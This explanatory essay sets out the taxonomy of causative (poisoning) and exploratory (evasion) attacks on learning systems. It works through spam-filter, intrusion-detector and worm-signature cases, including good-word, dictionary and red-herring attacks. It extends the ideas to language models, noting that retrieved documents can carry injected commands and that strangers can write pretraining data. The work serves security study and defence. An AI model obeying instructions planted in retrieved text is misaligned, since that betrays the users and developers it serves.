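# Causative and exploratory attacks, and the line between training time and test time

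## How learning systems are trained, used and attacked

A causative attack on a machine-learning system tries to influence what the system learns by controlling some of its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't interfere with training, but probes the trained system or exploits errors it already makes. Both terms come from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a Berkeley paper about what an attacker could do to a spam filter or an intrusion detection system (software that watches network traffic for break-ins). Researchers now more often use the terms poisoning, which means corrupting the data or the model during training, and evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it.

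The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks and the one between training time and test time both presuppose a system that learns first and is used afterwards. That was roughly true of many classifiers in 2006, but it is much less obviously true of a chatbot, whose makers train it in several rounds, let it read web pages while it answers, and may then train it further on what its users typed.

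### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answer. To build a spam filter, for example, somebody collects old messages and marks each one as spam or legitimate. A learning procedure uses these marked messages to produce a classifier, a rule that labels any message as spam or legitimate. The filter then uses the classifier to determine which new, unmarked messages reach the inbox.

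Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) put this into symbols four years later in a longer paper, *The security of machine learning*. The training set X is a list of N pairs (x, y), where x is a message and y is its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Training is a single step, f = H(X), in which the learning procedure H produces the classifier f.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes SpamBayes, a real spam filter that takes that step mostly by counting. It splits each message into tokens, roughly words, and counts how often each token appears in spam and in legitimate mail. From these counts it gives every token a spam score, a smoothed estimate of the probability that a message containing the token is spam. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the message's tokens, treating them as independent, and compares the result with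 two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

The token scores are the filter's parameters, the numbers inside a model that training sets. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, the parameters are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, and people usually call them weights. Training time is when an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's mistakes. Test time is when people use the trained model, and "inference" and "deployment time" mean much the same thing.

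Plenty of learning procedures that look nothing like SpamBayes follow one recipe. H searches a family of candidate functions for the f that makes this quantity smallest, with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in X:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The loss ℓ penalises each training example on which f(x) differs from the label y. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated f is, and λ sets how much that complexity counts, to keep the procedure from memorising its examples. The sum includes only messages already received, not the future mail that the filter will have to judge.

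### Stationarity, and two ways to break it

Generalizing from old mail to new mail requires an assumption, usually stationarity, which means that future inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data. If P_T is the distribution behind the training data and P_E is the distribution behind the inputs that f receives in use, stationarity means P_T = P_E. When this holds, a low error on the training set is decent evidence of a low error later. The assumption often fails without an attack, for example when people change jobs and their mail changes as a result. An attacker can also make it fail on purpose, by changing either the training data or the inputs that f receives in use.

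An attacker can influence a spam filter through its training data. For example, if the word "meeting" has appeared in 100 of the marked messages, 95 of them legitimate and 5 of them spam, a plain count gives a message containing it a 5 per cent chance of being spam. The attacker then sends 95 junk messages containing the word, and the recipient marks them as spam, which adds them to the training set. "Meeting" has now appeared in 100 spam messages and 95 legitimate ones, so its score rises to a little over 51 per cent, and the filter becomes more likely to treat ordinary office mail as spam. SpamBayes smooths its counts and weighs all the other words too, so the real numbers would differ, but the score would still rise. The attacker did not break into anything, and every label in the training set is correct.

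The attacker can instead change the inputs that arrive after training. The spammer leaves the scores alone and rewrites the spam, replacing telltale words with rarer synonyms or adding words that are common in legitimate mail. The classifier f is still the function that H produced from honest data, but it misclassifies the rewritten spam because that mail is unlike the mail it was trained on. Barreno and colleagues see the crux of the security problem as strengthening learning methods against a broken stationarity assumption, whether the attacker breaks it by changing the training data or the later inputs.

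According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an attacker who wants to tamper with training data usually cannot reach the existing database but may well be able to supply new data to it. Defenders often collect malware samples for training from web repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks, and anyone can send malware to a honeypot. A mail filter is vulnerable in the same way if its owner periodically retrains it on new mail.

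### How a language model gets built, and who writes its data

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages that overlap in practice, from data collection to updates after release. For an attacker, the important thing about each stage is who can write its input data.

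Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. The model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. Many developers say little about what the corpus contains, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled web pages, academic PDFs, public code on GitHub, mathematical writing, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. So anyone with a website, a public code repository or a Wikipedia account can write pretraining data.

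A page published on the web may still be left out of the training corpus. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, ran classifiers that rate the quality of each page, and then sampled unevenly from what remained. In one of their examples, the lowest-rated 40 per cent of the text is dropped and the top 5 per cent is included seven times. A planted page can therefore be dropped or repeated depending on its quality score, so the attacker's share of the crawl may be a poor guide to the contamination rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls.

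The same team then ran a shorter round of training, called midtraining, on about 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team labels about 57 billion of those tokens as synthetic, meaning that software, often another language model, generated or rewrote them. One synthetic set consists of flashcards made from Reddit material. A stranger's post can therefore reach the model after another model has reworded it, and the operators of those other models also have some say over the data.

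Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, changing the same parameters that pretraining set. In its simplest form, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of good answers to requests. Developers usually add rounds in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, or generates its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. The data comes from a smaller group than in pretraining, made up of the developer's staff, paid annotators, other models and sometimes a large pool of outside participants who rate answers. Organizations other than the original developer can also fine-tune a model. A hospital might train a general model further on radiological images, in which case the data comes from the hospital and its suppliers.

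Deployment comes next, when the model goes into a product and people start using it. The product contains more than the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, but the context changes from one answer to the next. The context is everything the model reads when producing an answer, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any worked examples, and any documents the system has fetched.

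In retrieval, the system searches a store of documents, called a retrieval index, for passages that bear on the user's question and copies them into the context. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that shares its title with the 2011 paper, illustrates this with an invented company, ACME. The system prompt tells the model to act as a concise financial assistant, and the user asks for ACME's net income in the first quarter of 2020. The system finds ACME's results for that quarter and puts them in the context, and the model answers that net income was $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. The figure doesn't have to be stored in the model's parameters, so replacing the documents changes the answer without retraining.

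In that exchange, the application's developer wrote the instructions, the user wrote the question, and someone else wrote the documents, perhaps a stranger if the index draws on the open web. The model receives all of this text through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this channel doesn't separate data from instructions, so an attacker who can edit a document can insert commands into it.

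A planted page also makes up a much larger share of a context than of a pretraining corpus. The Olmo 3 models accept contexts of up to about 65,000 tokens, so a page of 650 tokens would fill one per cent of a full context, but only roughly one ten-billionth of the pretraining corpus. However, the page does not remain in the context after the answer is finished unless the system fetches it again, whereas anything the model learned in pretraining stays in its parameters for every user.

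The last stage leads back to the earlier ones, because developers collect feedback from users, watch for problems, and update the system by fine-tuning it again or connecting it to databases of recent facts. Updating takes less time than starting over. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train and evaluate, and about 47 of those went on pretraining and the two stages that extend it. But when a developer fine-tunes on material from users, those users begin to write some of the training data.

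### What a threat model is

Whether a system is vulnerable depends on who is attacking it. Barreno and colleagues define a threat model as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. For the spam filter, plausible attackers include a spammer who wants junk mail to get through and an unscrupulous merchant who wants the filter to block a competitor's mail. Both can compose and send any message they like, but they can't choose the labels, at least when a careful person assigns them. Barreno and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, following the usual security principle that it is better to overestimate an opponent than to underestimate one.

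How much of the training data the attacker controls often decides the outcome, so a threat model should specify that fraction. An attacker who controls all of the data can probably keep the learner from learning anything useful, but a small fraction can also be enough. Barreno and colleagues cite a result that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. If the goal is a classifier with an error rate of at most ε, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent success whenever β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 1 per cent error, that is just under 1 per cent of the data. The proof concerns a worst-case attacker in one formal model of learning, and many real systems fall outside that model, so the result doesn't predict how much data an attacker would need to defeat a particular spam filter.

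For generative systems such as chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues list four attacker capabilities. An attacker may be able to control some of the training data, query the model, control outside resources that the model reads while running, or change the parameters directly, for instance because the developer has published them. An attacker can have several of these capabilities at once.

The Berkeley taxonomy sorts attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative from exploratory attacks. The second is the kind of harm: integrity attacks get hostile inputs through, availability attacks cause errors that make the system unusable, and privacy attacks, a later addition by Huang and colleagues, extract confidential information. The third is how specific the target is, from one chosen message to any mistake. Causative and exploratory attacks can both do any of these kinds of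 harm, with any degree of specificity, so influence can be studied separately.

Influence is easy to settle for a filter that is trained once and then left alone, because the attacker either touched the training data or did not. It is harder to settle when someone edits a public web page. The edited page may become pretraining data for a model due next year, a passage that a retrieval system gives to a finished model this afternoon, or both, and the editor may neither know nor care which. How, then, does attacking the learning differ from attacking the learned model, and when can anyone tell the two apart?

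## How causative and exploratory attacks were first defined

Barreno and colleagues introduced the two terms in 2006, using the running example of an intrusion detector that labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion. They defined causative attacks as those that "alter the training process through influence over the training data". Exploratory attacks don't alter the training process but "use other techniques, such as probing the learner or offline ...". Probing means sending the detector inputs and watching how it responds. Barreno and colleagues don't explain offline analysis, but it presumably includes studying a copy of the detector on one's own computer.

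Barreno and colleagues reserve the word "attack" for something done to the learning system, and call a break-in on the computers behind it an "intrusion". Finding a packet that the detector lets through is an attack, and using that packet to take over a server is an intrusion. This is probably why they define exploratory attacks by what the attacker finds out. In their list of attacks, a causative attacker gets the detector to permit an intrusion, while an exploratory attacker finds an intrusion that the detector already permits.

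In 2010, Barreno and colleagues wrote that exploratory attacks "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". The attacker can send the classifier new inputs and may or may not see its decisions. Probing is optional, since an attacker with enough prior knowledge of the algorithm and the training data might find a damaging error without sending any queries. The 2006 wording also allowed for offline analysis, but it required the attacker to be looking for something. The 2010 wording drops that requirement, so reusing a trick that someone else posted on a forum also counts as an exploratory attack.

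The newer wording doesn't quite fit all of its own examples, though. Suppose a detector blocks any machine that sends intrusions, and an attacker gets an innocent machine blocked by sending intrusions that appear to come from it. Barreno and colleagues count this as an exploratory attack on availability, but the detector classified every packet correctly, and the mistake is in the blocking policy. The example is exploratory because the attacker did not affect training. They found few attacks of this kind on learning components, and suspected that there are easier ways to cause a denial of service without influencing training.

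In 2011, Huang and colleagues again defined exploratory attacks in terms of discovering information. Their attacker probes the detector "to discover information about it or its training data". The privacy attacks they added to the taxonomy may explain the change, since the goal of those attacks is to obtain confidential information about the training data. They kept the 2006 definition of causative attacks.

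### The two games

To make the definitions precise, Barreno and colleagues model an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The attacker's moves are procedures for producing data: A_train for the data that the system learns from, and A_eval for the data that it meets afterwards. (The 2010 paper has A_T and A_E for these.) The exploratory and causative games go through the same steps:

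1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses A_eval in the exploratory game, and both A_train and A_eval in the causative game.
3. In the exploratory game, the training distribution P_T is out of the attacker's reach. In the causative game, A_train produces it.
4. A sample from P_T becomes the training set X, and training produces the classifier f = H(X).
5. A_eval takes X and f as inputs and produces the evaluation distribution P_E.
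6. A sample from P_E becomes the evaluation set E, and the players add up the cost of f's decisions on it.

The total cost is this sum over every pair (x, y) in E:

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The cost function C assigns a number to each combination of an input, its true label and the label f gave it. Barreno and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker gains as much as the defender loses. The game represents the kind of harm and the choice of target only through C. For an integrity attack, C is high when f labels an intrusion as normal, and for an availability attack, it is high when f blocks normal traffic. If the attack is targeted, C is high for only a few inputs.

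The attacker chooses A_eval before f exists, but A_eval is a rule, so it can still depend on f once training has produced it. How much of X and f the rule can use varies with the setting. At one extreme the attacker knows both completely. In other settings the attacker has to probe f by querying it and working from the answers.

The limits on A_train also vary, and Huang and colleagues describe two common cases. In one, the attacker can insert a limited number of examples with any content. In the other, the attacker can alter any or all of the examples, but only slightly. The second case fits a detector that learns from traffic volumes, because each of its data points covers a slice of time in which many other people are also sending traffic.

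### What an attacker can do, and when

The games differ only in whether the attacker gets to choose A_train. The distinction therefore concerns what the attacker can do, and Barreno and colleagues call this axis of the taxonomy the attacker's capability. It doesn't directly concern when the attacker acts. For example, an attacker might record all of a company's network traffic while its detector is gathering training data, and later use the recording to design an intrusion that looks normal. The attacker started work before training finished, but the attack is exploratory because the attacker changed nothing that the detector learned from.

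Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, defines the axis by capability, but his introduction describes exploratory attacks by their timing, as taking place "post-training". In the corresponding sentence of the 2010 paper, they "exploit existing weaknesses" instead. Barreno's thesis also explains why the capability matters. Many systems perform badly on a cleverly modified input, whether or not they learn, but only a system that learns from data can be misled into forming the wrong model.

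A causative attacker can also do everything an exploratory attacker can. Both choose A_eval, and a causative attacker who picks an A_train that reproduces the honest training distribution is playing the exploratory game. A causative attacker can therefore do at least as much damage as an exploratory attacker with the same knowledge. In this sense the two classes are nested, even though any single attack gets only one of the two labels. A learning procedure that tolerates bad training data is thus only part of a defense, because the same attacker may also disguise later inputs.

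The games are nested, but some real attackers don't fit that structure. Huang and colleagues point out that a causative attacker may control only the training data. For example, someone who wants a spam filter to block other people's legitimate mail can't control what that mail says.

Both games consist of one round of training followed by one round of evaluation. Barreno and colleagues then briefly describe an iterated game, in which the players remember all earlier rounds and try to minimise their total cost. They don't specify there how the evaluation set E of one round might end up in the training set X of the next. But they mention elsewhere that a classifier may retrain on the data it has accumulated, and a diagram in Barreno's thesis shows E merging into X whenever the learner retrains.

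Once E feeds into X, the definitions become awkward to apply, because an attacker who had only A_eval now influences the next version of f. The same input is part of an exploratory attack in the first round and a causative attack in the second, even if the attacker sent it only once and doesn't know that the system retrains. The 2006 paper already warned that continuous training could make causative attacks simpler.

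### How much training data an attacker needs

The causative game doesn't specify how much of X an attacker has to control. Kearns and Li (1993) had answered a version of that question in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, long before the taxonomy existed. Their limit on the attacker's share of the examples is ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the classifier's permitted error rate. For a classifier that should be right at least 90 per cent of the time, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1 per cent.

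In their model, the learning algorithm can draw examples from either of two classes, say malicious and harmless. It must, with high probability, produce a classifier whose error rate is below ε on each class. On each draw, the attacker supplies the example instead with probability β. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct answer, the honest distributions and the algorithm's internal state.

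The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. There are four possible inputs, u, v, w and z. In situation A, u and v are malicious, while w and z are harmless. In situation B, v and w are malicious, while u and z are harmless. Only u and w change labels between the situations. These two inputs are also rare. An uncorrupted malicious example is u with probability ε in situation A, or w with probability ε in situation B, and is otherwise v.

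When the algorithm asks for a malicious example and the attacker gets to answer, the attacker gives the wrong disputed input, which is w in situation A and u in situation B. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1/11, eleven such requests in situation A bring, on average, one w from the attacker and ten honest examples, nine v and one u. In situation B, they bring one u from the attacker and ten honest examples, nine v and one w. Either way, the algorithm receives nine v, one u and one w on average. The same method works for harmless examples, with z in place of v.

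A classifier that is good enough in situation A must label u as malicious and w as harmless, and one that is good enough in situation B must do the opposite. The data look the same in both situations, so neither more data nor a better algorithm can help. The formula comes from setting the attacker's share of a disputed input equal to the honest share, β = (1 − β)ε, and solving for β. An attacker with a larger share can reduce it to this limit by behaving honestly some of the time.

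Errors chosen by an attacker can do much more harm than random ones. Kearns and Li contrast their result with earlier work by Angluin and Laird on random noise, in which each label has a fixed chance of being wrong. Some kinds of classifier remain learnable under random noise at any fixed rate below one half, so an algorithm might cope with 40 per cent of its labels flipped at random and still fail against an attacker who controls 10 per cent.

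Staying under the limit doesn't guarantee success. For the finite families of classifiers in their paper, Kearns and Li show that if β is below ε/4, or 2.5 per cent in the example, a classifier that nearly minimises its disagreements with a large enough sample will probably be good enough. But finding such a classifier may take an impractical amount of computation. The number of examples required also rises as β approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, it grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ², where Δ is the gap between β and the limit, so halving the gap roughly quadruples that part of the requirement.

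In terms of the games, the attacker in this proof has A_train but no A_eval, because Kearns and Li measure the error on the honest distributions, which the attacker can't change. The attack is purely causative, and an attacker who could also choose the later inputs would be at least as dangerous.

### Mimicry, allergy and red herring attacks

In their 2010 survey, Barreno and colleagues used the taxonomy to sort attacks that other security researchers had published. They called several of these mimicry attacks and classed them as exploratory. In 2002, Tan and colleagues attacked stide, an intrusion detector that examines the sequence of system calls (requests that a program makes to the operating system) through a window of fixed length. They rewrote exploits of two standard programs, passwd and traceroute, to reach the same ends through different calls. Every sequence in the rewritten exploits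 that didn't occur in normal behaviour was longer than stide's window. If the window covers six calls, for example, and the shortest unusual sequence is seven calls long, every window looks normal.

Wagner and Soto independently developed mimicry attacks on another detector, pH, and a method for testing whether a detector is vulnerable to a mimicry version of a given exploit. An attacker who knows the window length and the normal sequences could plan such an attack without probing the detector, and the attack does not change what the detector has learned.

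The allergy attack, which Chung and Mok published in 2006 and 2007, is causative. It targets Autograph, a system that learns to block worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Autograph looks for machines that seem infected, mainly because they scan the network, and derives blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker's machine scans the network to look infected, then sends packets that resemble the legitimate traffic to a particular service. Autograph learns a rule that blocks the service's real users. The attacker doesn't need to do anything more, because the traffic that Autograph wrongly blocks comes from those users.

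The red herring attack combines both kinds of move. Newsome, Karp and Song aimed it at Polygraph in *Paragraph* (2006). Polygraph generates signatures for worms that change their appearance from copy to copy. Some strings of bytes may have to stay the same in every copy for the worm to exploit a particular weakness, so one of Polygraph's learning methods collects the strings that occur in every worm sample it has seen and flags any traffic that contains all of them. The attacker adds useless strings to the early copies of the worm so that Polygraph includes them in the signature. Later copies leave out some of these useless strings and get through.

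Every training example in this attack is a real worm with the correct label. Newsome and colleagues stress this because a defender can guard against mislabelled samples with a slow but reliable check of whether a sample takes over a program, but that check doesn't help against correctly labelled worms.

In a randomized version of the attack, each useless string appears in each copy with probability p. After Polygraph has collected s samples, some of the strings will have appeared in all of them by chance, and the signature will require them. Newsome and colleagues calculated that, with α useless strings, the expected share of worm copies that the signature misses is 1 − p^(αp^s). With 400 strings and p = 0.995, about 147 strings should still be in the signature after 200 samples, and it should miss about 52 per cent of new copies. The researchers tested this with a real exploit of a web server,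 hiding 400 two-byte strings in padding that the exploit needed anyway, and the measured rates matched the formula.

They also modelled how far a worm could spread among a million vulnerable computers while Polygraph monitored 1,000 addresses. They favoured the defender by assuming that Polygraph recognises every worm sample that reaches those addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. A worm that only varied its appearance would infect 4,990 computers, about 0.5 per cent, before a correct signature stopped it. With randomized red herrings and p = 0.999, it would infect 305,000. These projections are for a worm that picks its targets at random, but they give an idea of how much correctly labelled data can harm a learner.

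The weakness depends on how the system learns. The same attacks have little effect on Polygraph's other main method, a Bayesian learner that scores strings by how much more often they occur in worms than in innocent traffic. Newsome and colleagues attacked this learner by adding strings that also occur in a small part of the innocent traffic, which forces the defender to choose between blocking that traffic and missing the worm. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) later extended this work from individual systems to general limits on learning signatures by extracting patterns.

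The most damaging version in the spread model was the dropped red herring attack, which reached 330,000 computers. Every copy of the worm starts out with all 400 useless strings. Once Polygraph has published a signature that requires them, the attacker leaves out one string, and the signature misses every new copy until Polygraph catches one and updates. The attacker then leaves out another. The attack takes repeated rounds of training, and the attacker has to find out when a new signature has appeared, which is the kind of discovery that counts as exploratory under the 2006 definition. A copy that evades the current signature is an evaluation input, and if it reaches a monitored address, it is also the next training example.

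## One spam message as a test-time attack and as training data

The spam filter SpamBayes offers a practical test of these definitions because researchers attacked it in both ways. In 2004, Wittel and Wu tried to get spam past a trained copy. In 2008, the Berkeley group tried to spoil the filter through the mail it trains on. Both attacks used messages stuffed with ordinary, innocent words.

### Adding good words to get past a filter

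SpamBayes is a Bayesian filter whose scores are based on word counts. Graham (2003) writes in *So Far, So Good* that there are only two ways to get past such a filter, using fewer bad words or adding more good ones. The second is now called a good-word attack. It is difficult because the best words, such as the names of the recipient's friends, differ from person to person, and a spammer has no obvious way to learn them.

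Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the filter POPFile that he presented at a conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the modified messages got through. In the second, he also included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter of his own on the words he had added. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a participant in *spam classification breaker*, a 2004 mailing-list discussion, guessed that he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Blocking remote images stops the second attack.

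Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, had much more success without any feedback. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, then took a short advertisement that it classified as spam and added random words, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. When they added 100 words from a dictionary, SpamBayes labelled 978 versions unsure and none legitimate. When they added 100 words from a list of common English words, it labelled 943 legitimate. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version.

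Tony Meyer raised doubts about the set-up on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, but his own rerun also showed a weakness. In Meyer (2004), *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, adding 100 common words to the advertisement got 781 of 1,000 versions labelled legitimate. Without the added words, the advertisement's spam score was only about 0.93 in his test, compared with 1.0 in the original test, so it started closer to being labelled legitimate.

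Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, worked on a larger scale, with 500,000 training messages labelled by Hotmail users. They attacked a naive Bayes filter, which scores each word separately, and a maximum entropy filter, which fits all the word weights together. For each, they estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy.

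An attacker who can send test messages to the filter needs far fewer words. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the legitimate one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word, and the filter passes one and blocks the other. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the blocked version. Any word that gets it through is a good word. Against the maximum entropy filter, this took about 4,300 queries and produced lists of good words, 20 of which were enough to get spam through. A longer search for the best words took about 69,000 queries and cut the number of words needed to nine.

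Barreno and colleagues classify the attacks by Wittel and Wu and by Lowd and Meek as exploratory. In these attacks, the spammer finds or guesses what the filter has already learned, without changing the filter's word scores. Graham-Cumming's second attack involved training, but only the attacker's own filter learned from the results.

### Teaching SpamBayes to distrust ordinary words

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. A spammer could benefit because users who keep losing real mail may switch the filter off, and a dishonest contractor could use such an attack to hide a competitor's bid. In the paper's scenario, an organisation retrains SpamBayes periodically, for example every week, on everyone's mail. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over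 the headers, and every attack email enters the training set correctly labelled as spam.

SpamBayes first calculates a raw score p for each token: the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. It then smooths the score:

(s·x + n·p) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is a starting guess, and s is the weight of that guess. Repeating a token within one message doesn't increase n, so an attacker needs more messages to move a score further. SpamBayes classifies a new message by combining the scores of only the message's most significant tokens.

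An attacker can easily shift a rare token's score because the training set contains little evidence about it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a surname appears in four legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If the attacker adds 100 spam messages containing the surname, the score rises to 0.96. If those messages also contain a common word that was already in 1,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages, that word's score rises from 0.17 to 0.23. But Huang and colleagues point out that a rare token is also less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants to block.

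The dictionary attack includes as many words as possible, so the attacker doesn't have to choose among them. Under this scoring rule, adding a word to an attack email never lowers the expected spam score of the next legitimate message, so the ideal attack email would contain every possible token. Nelson and colleagues simulated that ideal and tried two realistic versions, one using the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary and the other using 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

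The initial training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1 per cent of the training set, reduced accuracy so much under every version of the attack that the researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. They counted legitimate messages labelled either spam or unsure as errors, since a user has to look through both.

The 1 per cent figure counts messages and understates the attack's size, because each attack email was very long. At 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original dataset. At 1 per cent, the attacker's tokens would therefore have outnumbered the original ones by roughly three to one.

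The focused attack needs shorter emails because it aims at one expected message. The contractor sends spam that names a rival company, its products and its employees. In the 2008 experiments, the initial inbox held 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and the researchers attacked 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages. When the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of guessing each token in the target, 100 attack emails caused SpamBayes to misclassify the target 32 per cent of the time. Those emails made up about 2 per cent of the enlarged training set. Barreno and colleagues later reported averages over 200 targets and found the effect comparable to that of the Usenet dictionary attack.

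Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small filters with and without a suspect message and discards the message if training on it causes too many errors. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't separate focused emails from ordinary spam, because a focused email targets a future message that may not resemble anything in the test set.

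### What happens when the filter learns from a good-word attack

A good-word message can have both kinds of effect. In this invented example, a filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. For each word, it divides the share of spam containing the word by the share of legitimate mail containing it, and the natural logarithm of the result is the word's score. It blocks any message whose word scores add up to more than zero. This filter resembles the naive Bayes filter that Lowd and Meek attacked, but it has no smoothing or adjustment for how much mail is spam.

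A spammer's advertisement contains two spam words, each found in 81 spam and 20 legitimate messages. Together they score +2.8, so the filter blocks the advertisement. The spammer then adds two good words, each found in 10 spam and 60 legitimate messages. Each good word scores ln(10/60) = −1.79, so the total falls to −0.79 and the message passes.

Suppose that recipients report 50 copies and the filter's owner retrains it with those copies labeled as spam. Each good word has now appeared in 60 of 1,050 spam messages, so its score rises to ln((60/1,050)/(60/1,000)) = −0.05. The spam words' scores rise too, and the filter blocks the next copy. After 200 copies, each good word scores +1.07 and counts as evidence of spam. The score of a legitimate message with both good words and no other informative words has risen from −3.58 to +2.14, so the filter blocks it.

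| Training data | Each good word | Padded spam | Legitimate message with both good words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original 2,000 messages | −1.79 | −0.79 | −3.58 |
| With 50 copies added as spam | −0.05 | +3.56 | −0.10 |
| With 200 copies added as spam | +1.07 | +7.06 | +2.14 |
| With 50 copies added as legitimate mail | −2.35 | −4.31 | −4.70 |

The same message is therefore exploratory on delivery and causative once the filter retrains on it.

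The last row of the table shows why the label matters. Some filters train automatically on every message, using their own classification as the label. Such a filter would label the padded spam as legitimate, and training on it would make the filter more likely to accept similar messages. If the owner instead trains only on mistakes that users report, spam enters the training set only after it gets past the filter and a user reports it, so the spammer has to evade the filter to influence its training.

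Retraining is also the best defence that Lowd and Meek found against good-word attacks. Their attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by 63 to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the filter and the word list. They then retrained the filters with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam contained good words, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attacks, and sometimes slightly more. These results don't separately show how retraining affected legitimate mail. Elsewhere, Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold to block 10 per cent of legitimate messages. If they did so again after retraining, the new threshold may have offset some of the harm from retraining.

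Wittel and Wu had called for research on how retraining with padded spam affects legitimate mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, provide some evidence. Using 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, they added 102 randomly chosen common words to every spam message, in both training and testing. Without padding, 84.7 per cent of the messages that their first filter labelled spam were spam, but with padding only 67.1 per cent were, which means roughly 235 legitimate messages were wrongly blocked instead of 87. For a second filter, which ignored uninformative words, the percentage fell from 94.5 to 84.5.

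Both filters caught all the padded spam, so the padding didn't help spam evade them once they had trained on it. Stern and colleagues doubted that anyone would carry out such an attack on purpose. The biggest spammers would have to cooperate, and any of them could get more mail delivered by dropping out. A filter with a long history of clean mail would also change slowly.

### "Bayesian poisoning" and the sender's intention

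People who worked on spam in the early 2000s often used one term for both effects. Stern and colleagues describe "Bayes poison" as padding meant to get one message accepted, then use "poison" for padding that corrupts the filter through training. A slide from SpamAssassin (2004), another spam filter, summarises their training attack under the heading "Bayes Evasion Theory", though one step is to force users to learn from the spam.

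Graham-Cumming divided Bayesian poisoning into two types by purpose. Type I attacks try to get spam delivered, and type II attacks try to make the filter block legitimate mail. This division doesn't match the one between exploratory and causative attacks. One of his experiments, for example, was a type I attack that was causative because it worked through the filter's training. He used a filter that trained on every message and sent it spam whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each new word slightly lowered the spam probability of all the others. After 341,700 such messages, the share of real spam that the filter caught had fallen from 99.8 per cent to just under 97 per cent.

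The sender's intention is a plausible test of whether an attack is causative. Without that test, nearly every piece of spam sent to a filter that retrains would count as a causative attack, including mail from spammers who have never thought about training. Intention also affects how people design their messages. A spammer who wants to evade a filter adds as few words as possible and has to keep the sales pitch, whereas a dictionary attacker wants as many words as possible and needs no pitch.

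But the filter's scores change by the same amount whatever the sender wanted. In the worked example, 200 copies from a watch seller and 200 identical copies from a saboteur would make the filter block the same legitimate mail. The owner usually can't tell which of them sent the copies, and would have to undo the same training in either case. Reject On Negative Impact doesn't require a guess about motives either, since it measures how a message affects accuracy.

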